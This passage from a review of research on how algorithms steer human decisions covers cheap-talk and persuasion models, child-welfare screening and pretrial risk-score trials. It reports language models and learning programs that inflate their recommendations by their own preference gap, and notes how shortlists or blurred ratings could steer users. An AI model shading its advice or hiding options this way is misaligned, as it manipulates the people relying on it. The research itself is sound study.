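There can be up to seven intervals at b = 0.01, but only two at b = 0.12. When b is 0.25 or higher, the advice can only be uninformative. A judge with b = 0.25 decides 0.75 whatever the algorithm recommends.

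The maximum number of intervals stays the same or falls as b rises. Xu and Dean mistakenly state at one point that it is nondecreasing in b, which would let the algorithm give finer advice as the disagreement grew. Their next sentence gives the correct direction, tying more informative advice to closer objectives, and Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) also give it correctly in their survey of experiments.

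The expected losses show what the lack of trust costs. Within an interval of width w, the judge's squared error averages w²/12, and the true state falls in that interval with probability w, so the judge's expected loss is the sum of w³/12 over the intervals. The algorithm bears the same loss plus b², because the judge always adds b. At b = 0.05:

| Situation | Judge's expected loss | Algorithm's expected loss |
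|---|---|---|
| Uninformative advice | 0.083 | 0.086 |
| Two intervals | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Three intervals | 0.016 | 0.018 |
| Algorithm committed to the truth | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Full control of a fixed-rule judge | 0.0025 | 0 |

(The last two rows let decisions and recommendations run up to 0.05 past the ends of the scale.)

If the algorithm could commit to telling the truth, its loss would fall from about 0.018 to 0.0025, roughly a seventh of its original value, and its typical miss would shrink from 0.14 to 0.05. It would give up the chance to shade its recommendations, but it gains little from shading when the judge expects it. The judge would benefit too, so the algorithm's freedom to mislead leaves both sides worse off, even in an equilibrium where it never sends a misleading recommendation.

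In every row except the last, the judge's average decision is 0.55, the average true state plus b. Advice makes the decisions more accurate but does not move their average closer to the algorithm's target of 0.5. This is because the judge's beliefs must average out to the prior, and here the decision rises by the same amount as the belief. Cheap talk therefore cannot systematically shift the decisions of a judge who reasons this way in the algorithm's favour.

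### Several equilibria, and help from a bad connection

The game with b = 0.05 has equilibria with one, two and three intervals, and the definition of equilibrium doesn't determine which one occurs. Uninformative advice is always an equilibrium, because the algorithm has no reason to inform a judge who ignores it, and the judge has no reason to read advice that carries no information. Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals if they compare equilibria before the algorithm sees the case. They may not both prefer it afterwards. For example, if the true state is 0.55, the uninformative equilibrium gives the algorithm exactly what it wants.

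Blume and colleagues discuss a criterion by Chen, Kartik and Sobel that selects the most informative equilibrium. It rejects an equilibrium if the sender would do better by revealing the state at one end of the scale, which is m = 1 in the worked case. If the algorithm revealed that state, the judge would choose 1.05, missing the algorithm's target of 1 by 0.05. The judge chooses 0.55 with uninformative advice and 0.85 with two intervals. Both choices miss by more than 0.05, so the criterion rejects both equilibria. With three intervals the judge chooses 0.983, which misses by less, so that equilibrium survives. An older test by Joseph Farrell rejects an equilibrium if some set of sender types could gain from a new message that only they would want the receiver to believe. In games of this kind, it rejects every equilibrium whenever one of them is informative, so theorists have no agreed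 reason to expect the most informative one.

An unreliable channel can carry more information than a reliable one. Blume and colleagues give an example that can be recast as a lending decision. Applicants are strong or weak with equal probability, and the officer can approve, reject or refer the case to a committee. A referral is worth 2 to both the algorithm and the officer. Approving a strong applicant is worth 3 to both, and rejecting one is worth 0 to both. Approving a weak applicant is worth 1 to the algorithm and 0 to the officer, and rejecting one is worth −1 to the algorithm and 3 to the officer.

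If the algorithm flagged only strong applicants, the officer would reject everyone without a flag. The algorithm would then flag weak applicants as well, which would raise its payoff from −1 to 1. The flag would then mean nothing, so the officer would refer every case.

Now suppose that half of the flags get lost. A missing flag then doesn't prove that an applicant is weak. The probability is only 2/3, so the officer is willing to refer the case. Leaving a weak applicant unflagged now earns the algorithm 2, while sending a flag would earn 1.5 on average. The algorithm therefore flags only the strong applicants, and each side's average payoff rises from 2 to 2.25. Someone still has to set the failure rate in advance and stop the algorithm from sending the flag twice.

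### People reveal too much and believe too much

In experiments, people share less information as their interests diverge, but they keep informing and believing each other well past the point where theory predicts they will stop. The standard evidence comes from Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (a 2003 working paper, published in a journal in 2006). One participant, the sender, saw a number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, with equal probability) and sent a message to another, the receiver, who chose an action from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by matching the number. The sender earned most if the action exceeded the number by a fixed amount, which was 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4 depending on the treatment. In the best equilibrium, the correlation between number and action falls from 1 to 0.87, 0.71 and then 0 as this amount rises.

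The correlation fell in the experiment too, but it remained clearly positive in the last treatment, where theory predicts that messages carry no information. When senders in that treatment sent the message "5", the true number was 1 in 44 percent of cases and 9 in only 5 percent. The true number averaged 3.25, whereas theory predicts an average of 5 for a meaningless message. A receiver who knew this pattern could have profited from it. Cai and Wang found no clear sign of learning over 31 rounds. Senders still conveyed more information than theory predicts when they had only noisy knowledge of the number, which counts against the idea that receivers were simply deferring to an expert.

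Cai and Wang classified about three quarters of the participants by how many steps ahead they reasoned. At the lowest level, senders always told the truth and receivers always believed them. One step up, senders reported the action they wanted, and receivers at the matching level subtracted the difference between the sender's preferred action and their own. These levels correspond to the opening rounds of Xu and Dean's alternating game, with different people stopping at different rounds. Average earnings were still close to the equilibrium prediction because the gains and losses from mismatched pairs roughly cancelled out.

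The most relevant result for steering comes from a reanalysis of this experiment by Groseclose (2021). Receivers who discount correctly should choose, on average, the same action they would have chosen without any message. In every version of the experiment, the receivers' actions instead shifted in the direction the senders preferred. On a scale from 0 to 1, where theory predicts 0, Groseclose estimates the degree to which a sender can fool a receiver at about 0.32. So the receivers were far from fixed-rule believers, but they discounted too little, and senders who exaggerated got part of what they wanted.

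Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar excess communication among participants in Taiwan, with both three and five possible states. Blume and colleagues describe an earlier market experiment by Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz in which sellers knew an asset's quality and could make unverifiable statements about it. Theory predicted that buyers would disregard the statements and that no trade would take place. Buyers often believed them and bid too much, so more trades went through and the market as a whole became more efficient, at the expense of gullible buyers. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reports that exaggeration and excess information both persist when people write free text instead of sending numbers, and that the change to text benefits senders more than receivers.

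It is less certain whether such gullibility lasts. Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with private information about their own preferences compete to influence one receiver. The senders exaggerated consistently and increasingly over time, and communication unraveled, much as it does in the alternating game. Cai and Wang saw no such trend with a single sender. Competition may explain the difference, but the designs differ in too many other ways to be sure.

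All of these senders were people, and some may have told the truth because they dislike lying. A program that maximises a score has no aversion to lying unless its developers build one in.

### Programs as senders

An algorithm could learn its recommendation rule by trial and error instead of solving for an equilibrium. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) studies a sender that uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The sender estimates the payoff from each message in each state, updates the estimate after each case, and sends messages with higher estimates more often. The receiver always knows the sender's current rule and responds optimally to it.

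When the program and the receiver have the same goal, the program learns to communicate well, even if its messages mean nothing at the start. In simulations with 21 possible states, it always captured at least 98 percent of the gain from full information, but never all of it. The program has to experiment with random messages to learn, so the receiver treats extreme messages with some caution, and the program learns to exaggerate to compensate.

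Calvano and colleagues prove that none of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria is stable under this kind of learning when the sender wants a higher action than the receiver and the gap between their preferences exceeds a small threshold, which depends on the spacing of the states. The program never settles on a rule. In simulations with gaps of 0.1 and 0.2, it grouped the highest states together and kept the lower states almost distinct, but the meanings of its messages kept changing. In each low state, it learned to send the message it had been using for a higher state. The messages for the lowest states then went unused and lost their meaning, the program began using them for states near the middle, and the cycle repeated.

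Both sides did better in this cycle than in the best equilibrium. The program gained only because more information got through, and it did not gain control in Xu and Dean's sense. The receiver decoded every message correctly as its meaning changed, so the average action never moved toward the sender's preference, and the program never had a round like round 2 of the alternating game. A loan officer could not follow a shifting code this closely. Calvano and colleagues conjecture that a receiver who lags behind would lead the program to overcorrect and could leave both sides with less information, but they have not yet tested this on people.

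Language models can play the same game without being trained on it. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a true state between 0 and 1, a preference gap b and the payoff rule, and asked each for one short message to the receiver. The receiver wanted to match the state, while the model's payoff was highest when the receiver's action was b above the state. The researchers collected 39,569 messages, with b ranging from 0 to 0.12.

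The models typically reported the true state plus the gap, b, and did not use intervals. With a state of 0.50 and a gap of 0.12, for example, a model would report 0.62. The messages were nearly the same whether the instructions emphasised payoff or honesty. Hasani Balyani and colleagues scored the messages on a scale from 0, where they reveal nothing, to 1, where they identify the state to within a twentieth of the range. For positive gaps, the average score fell from 0.96 to 0.82 as b rose, while the best equilibrium score would fall from 0.53 to 0.18. These averages exclude Llama 3.3 70B, which often ignored the required format.

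Some models could state the equilibrium when told how many intervals it contains. Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, depending on b. The four models without extended reasoning almost never did. The researchers then gave the models a number of intervals too high for any equilibrium. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, which suggests that it was doing some calculation of its own. Every other model did so in at most 2 percent, so they may have been filling in a familiar formula.

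The near-complete disclosure is weak evidence of honesty, because vagueness did not benefit the models in this experiment. The receiver was a statistical program that had learned how each model's messages related to the true state, so it could subtract the exaggeration and recover the state. With this receiver, the model's loss from revealing the state is b², or 0.014 at b = 0.12, compared with 0.050 from using the equilibrium intervals. Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that their results cannot show what the models would do where vagueness benefits them.

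A human reader may not make the subtraction. Someone who took the reported 0.62 at face value would choose 0.62, the action that maximises the model's payoff. The model would then fully control the reader's choice, even though the same message gains it nothing when the receiver is calibrated.

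## Choosing what a caseworker is told and when the caseworker decides

An algorithm that relies on cheap talk has little influence over a judge who expects to be steered, because its messages don't have to follow a fixed rule. A public agency can commit to such a rule by deciding how its software will report risk and then leaving the rule unchanged. It can also choose which cases its staff decide. Xu analyses these choices together, with the child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, as the motivating example.

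### How Allegheny County screens reports

Caseworkers in Allegheny County's intake office decide which reports of suspected child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which draws on county records to score each report from 1 to 20. The score reflects the estimated chance that a judge will order a child removed from the home within two years.

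In Xu's account, a high enough score sends a case to investigation automatically and a caseworker decides the rest, but the real system is less automatic. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024), when a case scores 18 to 20 and the household has a child under 16, the software shows the label "high-risk protocol" instead of a number and preselects an investigation. When a case scores 1 to 12 and the household has no child under 7, the software shows a low-risk label and sets the default to no investigation. Supervisors can override either default and regularly do. In an early study that the department cites, they overrode about a quarter of the investigations that the county then called mandatory. The department's current web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, still describes the tool as supporting professional judgment, not replacing it.

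The county already practises a mild form of information design, since a caseworker who sees the high-risk label cannot tell a score of 18 from a score of 20. It also withholds the score entirely from the investigators who take over a case.

Caseworkers have information of their own. During the tool's first year, a software fault made it show wrong scores for some reports. The caseworkers' decisions on those reports matched the correct scores, which they could not see, more closely than the scores they were shown. They must have been picking up similar information from the calls or the records.

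Xu assumes that investigations are burdensome to the caseworker, who therefore investigates too little. That would explain why caseworkers in the county dismissed a quarter of the highest-risk reports before the tool was introduced, but they also investigated almost half of the lowest-risk ones. Those risk levels are the tool's own estimates, though, so some of the apparent mistakes may reflect something the caseworker had heard on the phone.

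### Persuading a judge who knows the rule

Persuasion with commitment is influence through a disclosure rule fixed in advance, like the one behind the lender's flag. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) introduce it in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor who wants a conviction in every case. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so the judge convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and whom to subpoena, but must by law report the full result.

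With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to 30 convictions. The prosecutor's best investigation incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. It incriminates 60 people, 30 of them guilty, so the judge believes each has a probability of exactly 0.5 of being guilty and convicts all 60. The judge knows the remaining 40 defendants are innocent and acquits them.

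The judge knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions but still follows its result. The prosecutor can neither change the test afterwards nor hide the result, so an incriminating result means a 50 percent chance of guilt whatever the prosecutor's motives, and acquitting would be wrong as often as convicting. If the test incriminated 29 innocent people instead of 30, convicting would be better. Over 100 cases the judge decides 70 correctly, the same number as if they acquitted everyone, so all the benefit of the investigation goes to the prosecutor.

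A judge who could also make a commitment would do much better. Suppose the judge could credibly refuse to convict when their belief in guilt is below 0.9. The prosecutor could then incriminate at most 3 innocent defendants along with the 30 guilty ones, and the judge would be right 97 times in 100. But when a case arrives with a belief of 0.51, the judge does better to convict, and a prosecutor who expects this will ignore the threat.

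As with the lender's flag, the judge's beliefs must average to the prior, 0.3, which caps the conviction rate at 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend this reasoning to other problems with a graph. It plots the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief, with a string stretched over the top of the curve. The string's height at the prior is the highest expected payoff the sender can get from any disclosure rule. The prosecutor's payoff is 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more, so the string rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0 to 1 at a belief of 0.5. At the prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6.

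The sender gains only where the string lies above the curve. If the sender wanted a high number and the judge chose one that rose in proportion to the belief, as in the sliding-scale example of cheap talk, the curve would be a straight line and disclosure could not raise the average. A yes-or-no decision is easier to exploit because the prosecutor loses nothing when a judge who would have acquitted anyway becomes certain of innocence.

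Closer preferences can also lead the sender to reveal less information, the reverse of the usual pattern in cheap talk. A judge willing to convict at a 0.3 probability of guilt would convict all 100 defendants without an investigation, so the prosecutor would have no reason to conduct one.

Designing the best investigation requires knowing the judge's threshold. Robertson studies a judge who gives more weight to the loss from a wrongful conviction than to the gain from a just verdict, which raises the threshold. The prosecutor can still benefit when this aversion is extreme, but not if the prosecutor underestimates it. If the threshold is actually 0.6, an investigation designed for 0.5 produces no convictions, while full disclosure would have produced 30. Overestimating the threshold does less damage. An investigation designed for 0.7 produces about 43 convictions, when the best investigation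 would produce 50.

The prior matters as well. Rosenthal (2025), in *Data-Driven Persuasion*, considers an inexperienced prosecutor who knows only that the judge convicts 40 percent of defendants. The share who are guilty could be as low as 20 percent, if the judge's belief that the defendant was guilty was 0.5 at every conviction and 0 at every acquittal, or almost 70 percent, if it was 1 at every conviction and just under 0.5 at every acquittal.

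### When to let the caseworker decide

The judge in this example learns everything from the prosecutor. Xu's caseworker also receives a private signal, such as an impression from talking to the caller. The county first chooses what the algorithm will disclose. After seeing the algorithm's prediction, the county either decides the case itself or delegates it to the caseworker, who also sees the prediction.

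Suppose the county wants an investigation whenever the chance that a child is in danger exceeds 0.3, while the caseworker, who has to do the work, wants one only above 0.5. Xu calls the range between the two thresholds the disagreement interval. If the algorithm predicts a chance of 0.4, the county would want an investigation, but a caseworker with no other information would not.

Xu proves that delegation makes the county strictly better off exactly when the caseworker's two possible posteriors fall on opposite sides of both thresholds:

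posterior after a reassuring signal < both thresholds < posterior after a worrying signal

If the caseworker's impressions are right 80 percent of the time, a worrying one raises the belief to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) = 0.73 and a reassuring one lowers it to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.48) = 0.14, so the condition holds. If they are right only 55 percent of the time, the beliefs become 0.45 and 0.35, which are both inside the disagreement interval.

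To see what is at stake, let the county score 7 points for investigating a case in which a child is in danger, −3 for investigating a safe family and 0 for leaving a case alone. These numbers give it the threshold of 0.3. For 100 reports with a prediction of 0.4:

| Caseworker's accuracy | Belief after reassuring signal | Belief after worrying signal | Score if county investigates all | Score if caseworker decides |
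|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.14 | 0.73 | 100 | 188 |
| 55% | 0.35 | 0.45 | 100 | 0 |

The more accurate caseworker investigates after a worrying impression but not after a reassuring one, as the county would given the same impression. The less accurate caseworker never investigates, although the county would want to investigate every time. With these numbers, the county starts to benefit from delegating when the caseworker's accuracy reaches about 61 percent.

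The condition implies that the caseworker's two posteriors must be farther apart than the two thresholds, so the more the parties disagree, the more informative the caseworker's own impression must be. The prediction must also be uncertain enough for that impression to change the decision. At a public belief of 0.95, a reassuring impression from a caseworker who is right 80 percent of the time lowers the belief only to 0.83, and both parties would still investigate.

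### When a mandatory human or an accurate algorithm makes things worse

A rule that a person must always decide prevents the county from acting alone. In the 55 percent row of the table, the county loses all 100 points under that rule. Xu shows that the rule will cause such a loss at some predictions whenever the thresholds differ and neither of the caseworker's signals is conclusive.

Under such a rule, a better-informed caseworker can do more harm. Suppose the algorithm predicts a 0.6 chance of danger. A caseworker with 55 percent accuracy investigates every case, because a reassuring impression lowers the caseworker's belief that there is danger only to 0.55, and the county scores 300 per 100 reports. At 70 percent accuracy, a reassuring impression lowers the belief to 0.39. The caseworker then drops cases that the county would pursue, and the score falls to 258. At 85 percent accuracy,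 the belief falls to 0.21, the county agrees that these cases should be dropped, and the score rises to 339. If the county could take decisions back, it would never do worse because the caseworker knew more.

Xu treats Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, as a rule of this kind. That stretches the article, since a person can oversee and overrule a system without deciding every case. "Worse" here also means worse by the county's scoring. A family facing an unnecessary investigation might prefer the caseworker's higher threshold.

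The case against maximal accuracy is less intuitive. Suppose a caseworker who is 80 percent accurate handles 150 reports, 42 of which involve a child in danger. Without an algorithm, the caseworker investigates whenever a report seems worrying, as the county would want, and reaches about 34 of the 42 children.

When the most accurate algorithm available is added, it gives 30 reports a high rating, meaning an 80 percent chance of danger, and 120 a low rating, meaning a 15 percent chance. The county investigates the 30. For the other 120, a worrying impression raises the caseworker's estimate of the chance of danger only to 41 percent. The county would investigate at 41 percent but the caseworker doesn't, so nobody investigates the 18 dangerous cases in this group.

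In Xu's model, the remedy is to make the low rating less reassuring. Suppose the algorithm gives the low rating to 10 of the 30 reports that deserve a high one, chosen at random. The low rating now covers 130 reports and means a 20 percent chance of danger. A caseworker who then forms a worrying impression puts the chance of danger at 50 percent, just enough for an investigation.

| Algorithm | Dangerous cases investigated (of 42) | Safe families investigated (of 108) | County's score |
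|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.6 | 21.6 | 170 |
| Most accurate | 24 | 6 | 150 |
| Weakened low rating | 36.8 | 24.8 | 183 |

Hiding the low rating from the caseworker would not work, because a strategic caseworker who receives only the cases the county has not taken can infer that the algorithm rated them low.

Xu's general result also shows that when full accuracy is not best, the optimal algorithm is as informative as possible in one direction and withholds information in the other. Full accuracy is best if the algorithm is good enough, because people with different thresholds still agree about near-certain cases. In this example, if a low rating meant a 5 percent chance of danger, it would be worth disclosing in full.

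An agency would have trouble defending the weakened rating in public, because it suppresses warnings about eight dangerous cases, and a caseworker relying on their own impressions would miss one or two of them. The design also assumes that the caseworker applies Bayes' rule and that the county knows the caseworker's threshold and accuracy. Xu acknowledges that it is difficult to separate a person's bias from their private information with real data, and that users might stop trusting the algorithm if they detected that it was strategic.

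### What caseworkers do with scores

*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman and colleagues, 2026) analyses transcripts of caseworkers discussing scores while making decisions in another county, Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range and paid attention to very high and very low ones. This is roughly what a threshold model predicts, since a middling score seldom moves a caseworker across a threshold.

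But caseworkers were also unlikely to change a decision to match a score, even though the researchers found no principled resistance to the tool. When their decision differed from the score, caseworkers said that the algorithm gave too much weight to past records and to particular risk factors and lacked context. Some of these explanations may reflect private information and some may be rationalisation, and it is hard to tell which from the transcripts.

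After Allegheny County introduced the tool, caseworkers investigated fewer of the lowest-scoring reports and more of the highest-scoring ones. One analysis that the department cites estimates that the gap in investigation rates between Black and White children with the highest scores shrank from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. But the high-risk label and the preselected answer appear together, so the overall change does not show how much came from the information and how much from the default.

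It is also unclear whether the additional investigations were the right ones. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County* (2023) finds that investigations rose substantially among reports under the high-risk protocol of a later version of the tool, but the chance that an investigated child's case led to services fell by 8 percentage points. This chance also fell for a separate legal category of reports, which suggests that other policy changes explain at least part of the drop.

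### Five designs and their measured accuracy

Researchers can vary disclosure and delegation separately in an experiment, but seldom in a working hotline. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) reports a fact-checking experiment that did so. Participants judged whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. They could look things up and earned more for accurate answers. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, with its probabilities adjusted so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements it rated at 0.7 were true.

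In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. This gave the researchers a curve showing how often people were right at each displayed probability. If accuracy depends only on this probability and not on the disclosure rule behind it, as they assumed, the curve predicts the accuracy of untested designs. They then tested five designs on about 2,000 new participants.

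| Who decides, and what people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Person always decides, AI's probability hidden | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| Person always decides, one of three probability levels shown | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Person always decides, exact probability shown | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, its probability hidden otherwise | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, its probability shown otherwise | 75.1% | 74.9% |

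The AI alone would have been right 73.3 percent of the time. The best design let the AI decide when its probability was below 0.33 or above 0.69, because people would have done better in those ranges by copying it. At a probability of 0.5, people were right 62 percent of the time, while the AI's answer was no better than chance. Automating the confident cases also cut the average time people spent per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Once those cases were automated, showing people the AI's probability on the rest made no detectable difference.

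The division of labour resembles Xu's, with the machine acting when its confidence is high and the person deciding when it is low, but the reason for it is different. Participants were paid for accuracy, so they had no conflict of interest with the designer. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI, whose probability they could see. Participants did worse mainly because they were too sure of their own information. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29 percent were true.

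The first-stage curve implies that, for cases left to people, no coarser or vaguer display could beat the exact probability. This is evidence against blurring predictions when people share the designer's goal, but it does not test Xu's argument for blurring them when people's goals differ from the designer's. Blurring may also help by keeping people from reducing their effort. Participants spent about 40 percent less time on a statement when the AI's prediction was certain than when it was 0.5. The reduced effort did little harm here, but Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which a less precise AI led to better results because people kept working.

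The best display changes if the designer wants compliance instead of accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that people would follow the AI most often if they were shown only which of the two answers it recommends. A bare recommendation hides how uncertain the AI's answer is, which a person would need to know to decide whether to overrule it.

How much the human decision adds also depends on which AI is used. When the researchers replaced GPT-4o in their calculations with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in mid-2026, the best design still left some statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than full automation. This result may not hold for a hotline, where the caseworker hears things the software has no access to.

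### Narrowing the options

An algorithm that can remove options can trivially control even a strategic decision-maker by leaving only one. The wildfire experiment in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* tested how many options to leave. Players saw a forest of 100 tiles and extinguished one burning tile per turn while the fire spread at random. An AI agent scored every burning tile from 0 to 1, and the software blocked those scoring too far below the best. Depending on the cutoff, the player's choice ranged from any burning tile to only the highest-scoring one.

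Players who could choose only among tiles within about 0.1 of the top score lost about 30 percent fewer tiles to fire than unaided players and 2 percent fewer than the agent alone. If unaided players lost 40 of 100 tiles, for example, a 30 percent reduction would mean losing 28, and the number saved would rise by 20 percent, from 60 to 72. Removing most of a person's choice can therefore work better than removing all of it, at least in a simple game where the player and the agent have the same goal.

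*Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) studies shortlists when the algorithm and the person choosing have different preferences. It uses a mathematical model and simulations, with no human participants. The algorithm picks a few options according to its own ranking, and a person who sometimes misjudges their own preferences chooses among them. In one example, Alice prefers route 1 to route 2 and route 2 to route 3, but 10 percent of the time she mistakes route 2 for the best. Choosing alone, she takes route 1 in 90 percent of cases. If a map service offers only routes 1 and 3, she always takes route 1.

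A service that shared Alice's ranking would have offered routes 1 and 2 and left her error rate at 10 percent. The disagreement helps her because it replaces a tempting alternative with one she can easily reject. Song and colleagues prove that disagreement about the options a person values least always helps, while moving the person's favourite down the algorithm's ranking always hurts. If only the favourite has value, the ideal algorithm ranks it first and the others in reverse order of the person's preference.

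A designer who wanted Alice to take route 2 could use the same technique. If the designer offers her only routes 2 and 3, she will take route 2 every time, unless she notices that route 1 is missing and looks for it herself.

The same shortlisting algorithm usually serves many people, and Song and colleagues find that maximising their total benefit can leave some of them worse off than if they had chosen alone. If 99 percent of users have one set of preferences and 1 percent have the opposite, such an algorithm caters to the majority. Adding a little randomness to the shortlist can sometimes make everyone better off than they would be without the algorithm, because users can usually ignore an occasional unfamiliar option they dislike and are likely to pick one they value highly.

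## Pretrial risk scores and the judges who receive them

Several American courts have given judges algorithmic recommendations in ways that let researchers compare decisions with and without them. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre, 2026) reviews this literature and concludes that such aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. The average effects in the best field studies are consistent with this, but judges followed some recommendations much more than others.

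### From criminal record to recommendation

Shortly after an arrest, a judge or other court officer decides whether the defendant must put up money to go free while the case is pending. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which requires no deposit, and cash bail.

Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges a Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It rates the risk that the defendant will miss a court date and the risk of new criminal activity, each from 1 to 6, and flags an elevated risk of violent crime. It uses age and criminal history but not race or gender. Imai (2024) lists the points in slides for the talk *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* On the scale for new criminal activity, being 22 or younger adds 2 points, a pending charge 3, a misdemeanor conviction 1 and a past sentence to incarceration 2. A 21-year-old with all of these has 8 points,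 which convert to a score of 5. A 23-year-old with the same record has 6 points and a score of 4.

A second formula, the Decision Making Framework, converts the scores into a recommendation. Each jurisdiction writes its own version to reflect local resources and values, so the same scores can lead to different advice in different places. The judge can disregard the recommendation. In Dane County, a court commissioner makes the decision, and the county Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* notes that commissioners may use the scores but need not follow the recommendations. Commissioners also have the arresting officer's affidavit and may hear from the defense attorney about the defendant's family and job.

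A risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the court does not intervene. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that the score does not measure how bail would change that behavior. Some high-risk defendants would commit a crime without bail but not with it, while others would commit one either way. Both groups get the same score, although bail prevents crime only in the first group.

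### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner and the prosecuting and defense attorneys received the PSA scores and recommendation if a digit in the case number was even, and nobody in the hearing received them if it was odd. Researchers then tracked the defendants for two years.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in a paper with the same title as Imai's talk, analyze 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial. The software calculated a recommendation in every case, so they could compare it with the decision even when the commissioner had not seen it. Their counts give these rates of cash bail:

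| PSA recommendation | Cash bail when commissioner did not see it | Cash bail when commissioner saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 14.9% (89 of 599) | 11.4% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail | 43.3% (149 of 344) | 51.6% (173 of 335) |
| All cases | 25.2% (238 of 943) | 25.6% (243 of 948) |

Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9 percent of cases without the PSA and 75.5 percent with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points has a standard error of 2.0, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Imai's slides contain the same counts but also show mostly insignificant average effects on decisions. Both findings can hold because the recommendations moved some decisions toward cash bail and others away from it, leaving the overall rate almost unchanged.

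Measuring accuracy is harder. Ben-Michael and colleagues count a decision as correct if the judge gives cash bail to a defendant who would have misbehaved on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to a defendant who then behaves. But nobody can observe what a defendant given cash bail would have done on a signature bond.

Randomization avoids this problem. A digit in the case number determined whether commissioners saw the PSA, so the share of defendants who would behave on a signature bond should be the same in both groups. Suppose 70 in every 100 defendants would behave, and commissioners give signature bonds to 52 of those 70 without the PSA and 54 with it. Unnecessary cash bail then falls from 18 defendants in 100 to 16, even though nobody can identify which defendants these are. Researchers can therefore measure the change in the error rate without knowing the error rate.

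Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes, overall or by race or sex. The paper gives lower misconduct rates than the talk (18 percent of defendants missed court, compared with 29 percent in the slides), but the conclusion is the same.

They also estimated that following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than the commissioners imposed, especially for non-white defendants. That doesn't prove that commissioners are better at spotting risk, because a lenient commissioner can look accurate without knowing anything special about the defendants. Only about 5 percent of defendants committed a new violent crime, so giving everyone a signature bond would have been wrong only about 5 percent of the time on that measure.

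The final report on the trial, Griffin, Danser and colleagues' *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (2024), confirms that the effect on decisions was modest, though clearer for high scores. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, 45 percent got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it was not. Most of this decrease was matched by an increase in bail of $500 or less.

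These changes had no detectable effect on new criminal activity, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness. Twenty-eight percent of defendants in the PSA group and 27 percent in the other group engaged in new criminal activity. Griffin and colleagues suggest two likely reasons. The first is that the PSA did not sort people well, since defendants with high scores missed court only modestly more often than those with low scores. The second is that bail, by their estimate, changes the behavior of only about 5 percent of defendants. If that is right, even an algorithm that fully controlled the commissioners' decisions would have had little effect on crime.

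The trial may understate the PSA's effect on decisions, because the same commissioners handled both groups and could have applied what they learned from the PSA to cases without it. The accuracy estimates assume that the PSA affected defendants' behavior only through the commissioner's decision. But the Dane County Criminal Justice Council's *End of randomization on PSA used during pre trial initial appearance* (2019) notes that defendants knew they were in a study, and a defense attorney who had the printout could have mentioned it to a client.

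### Harsher judges in Utah

Commissioners in Dane County tended to be more lenient than the PSA, but judges in a second randomized trial, in four Utah counties, were much harsher. Imai and colleagues analyze 9,855 first arrests from the Utah trial. In 52.7 percent of all cases decided without the PSA, judges imposed cash bail although the PSA would have recommended release without cash bail. With the PSA, the share fell to 46.1 percent.

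These are shares of all cases, so they understate how often judges rejected lenient advice. When the PSA favored release without cash bail, judges released about 20 percent of defendants on those terms if they could not see the recommendation and 28 percent if they could. Overall agreement with the recommendations rose from about 42 to 48 percent, a gain similar to Dane County's. The recommendations thus changed the decisions of harsh and lenient judges by similar amounts, and neither group came close to following them consistently.

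### Sentencing in Virginia

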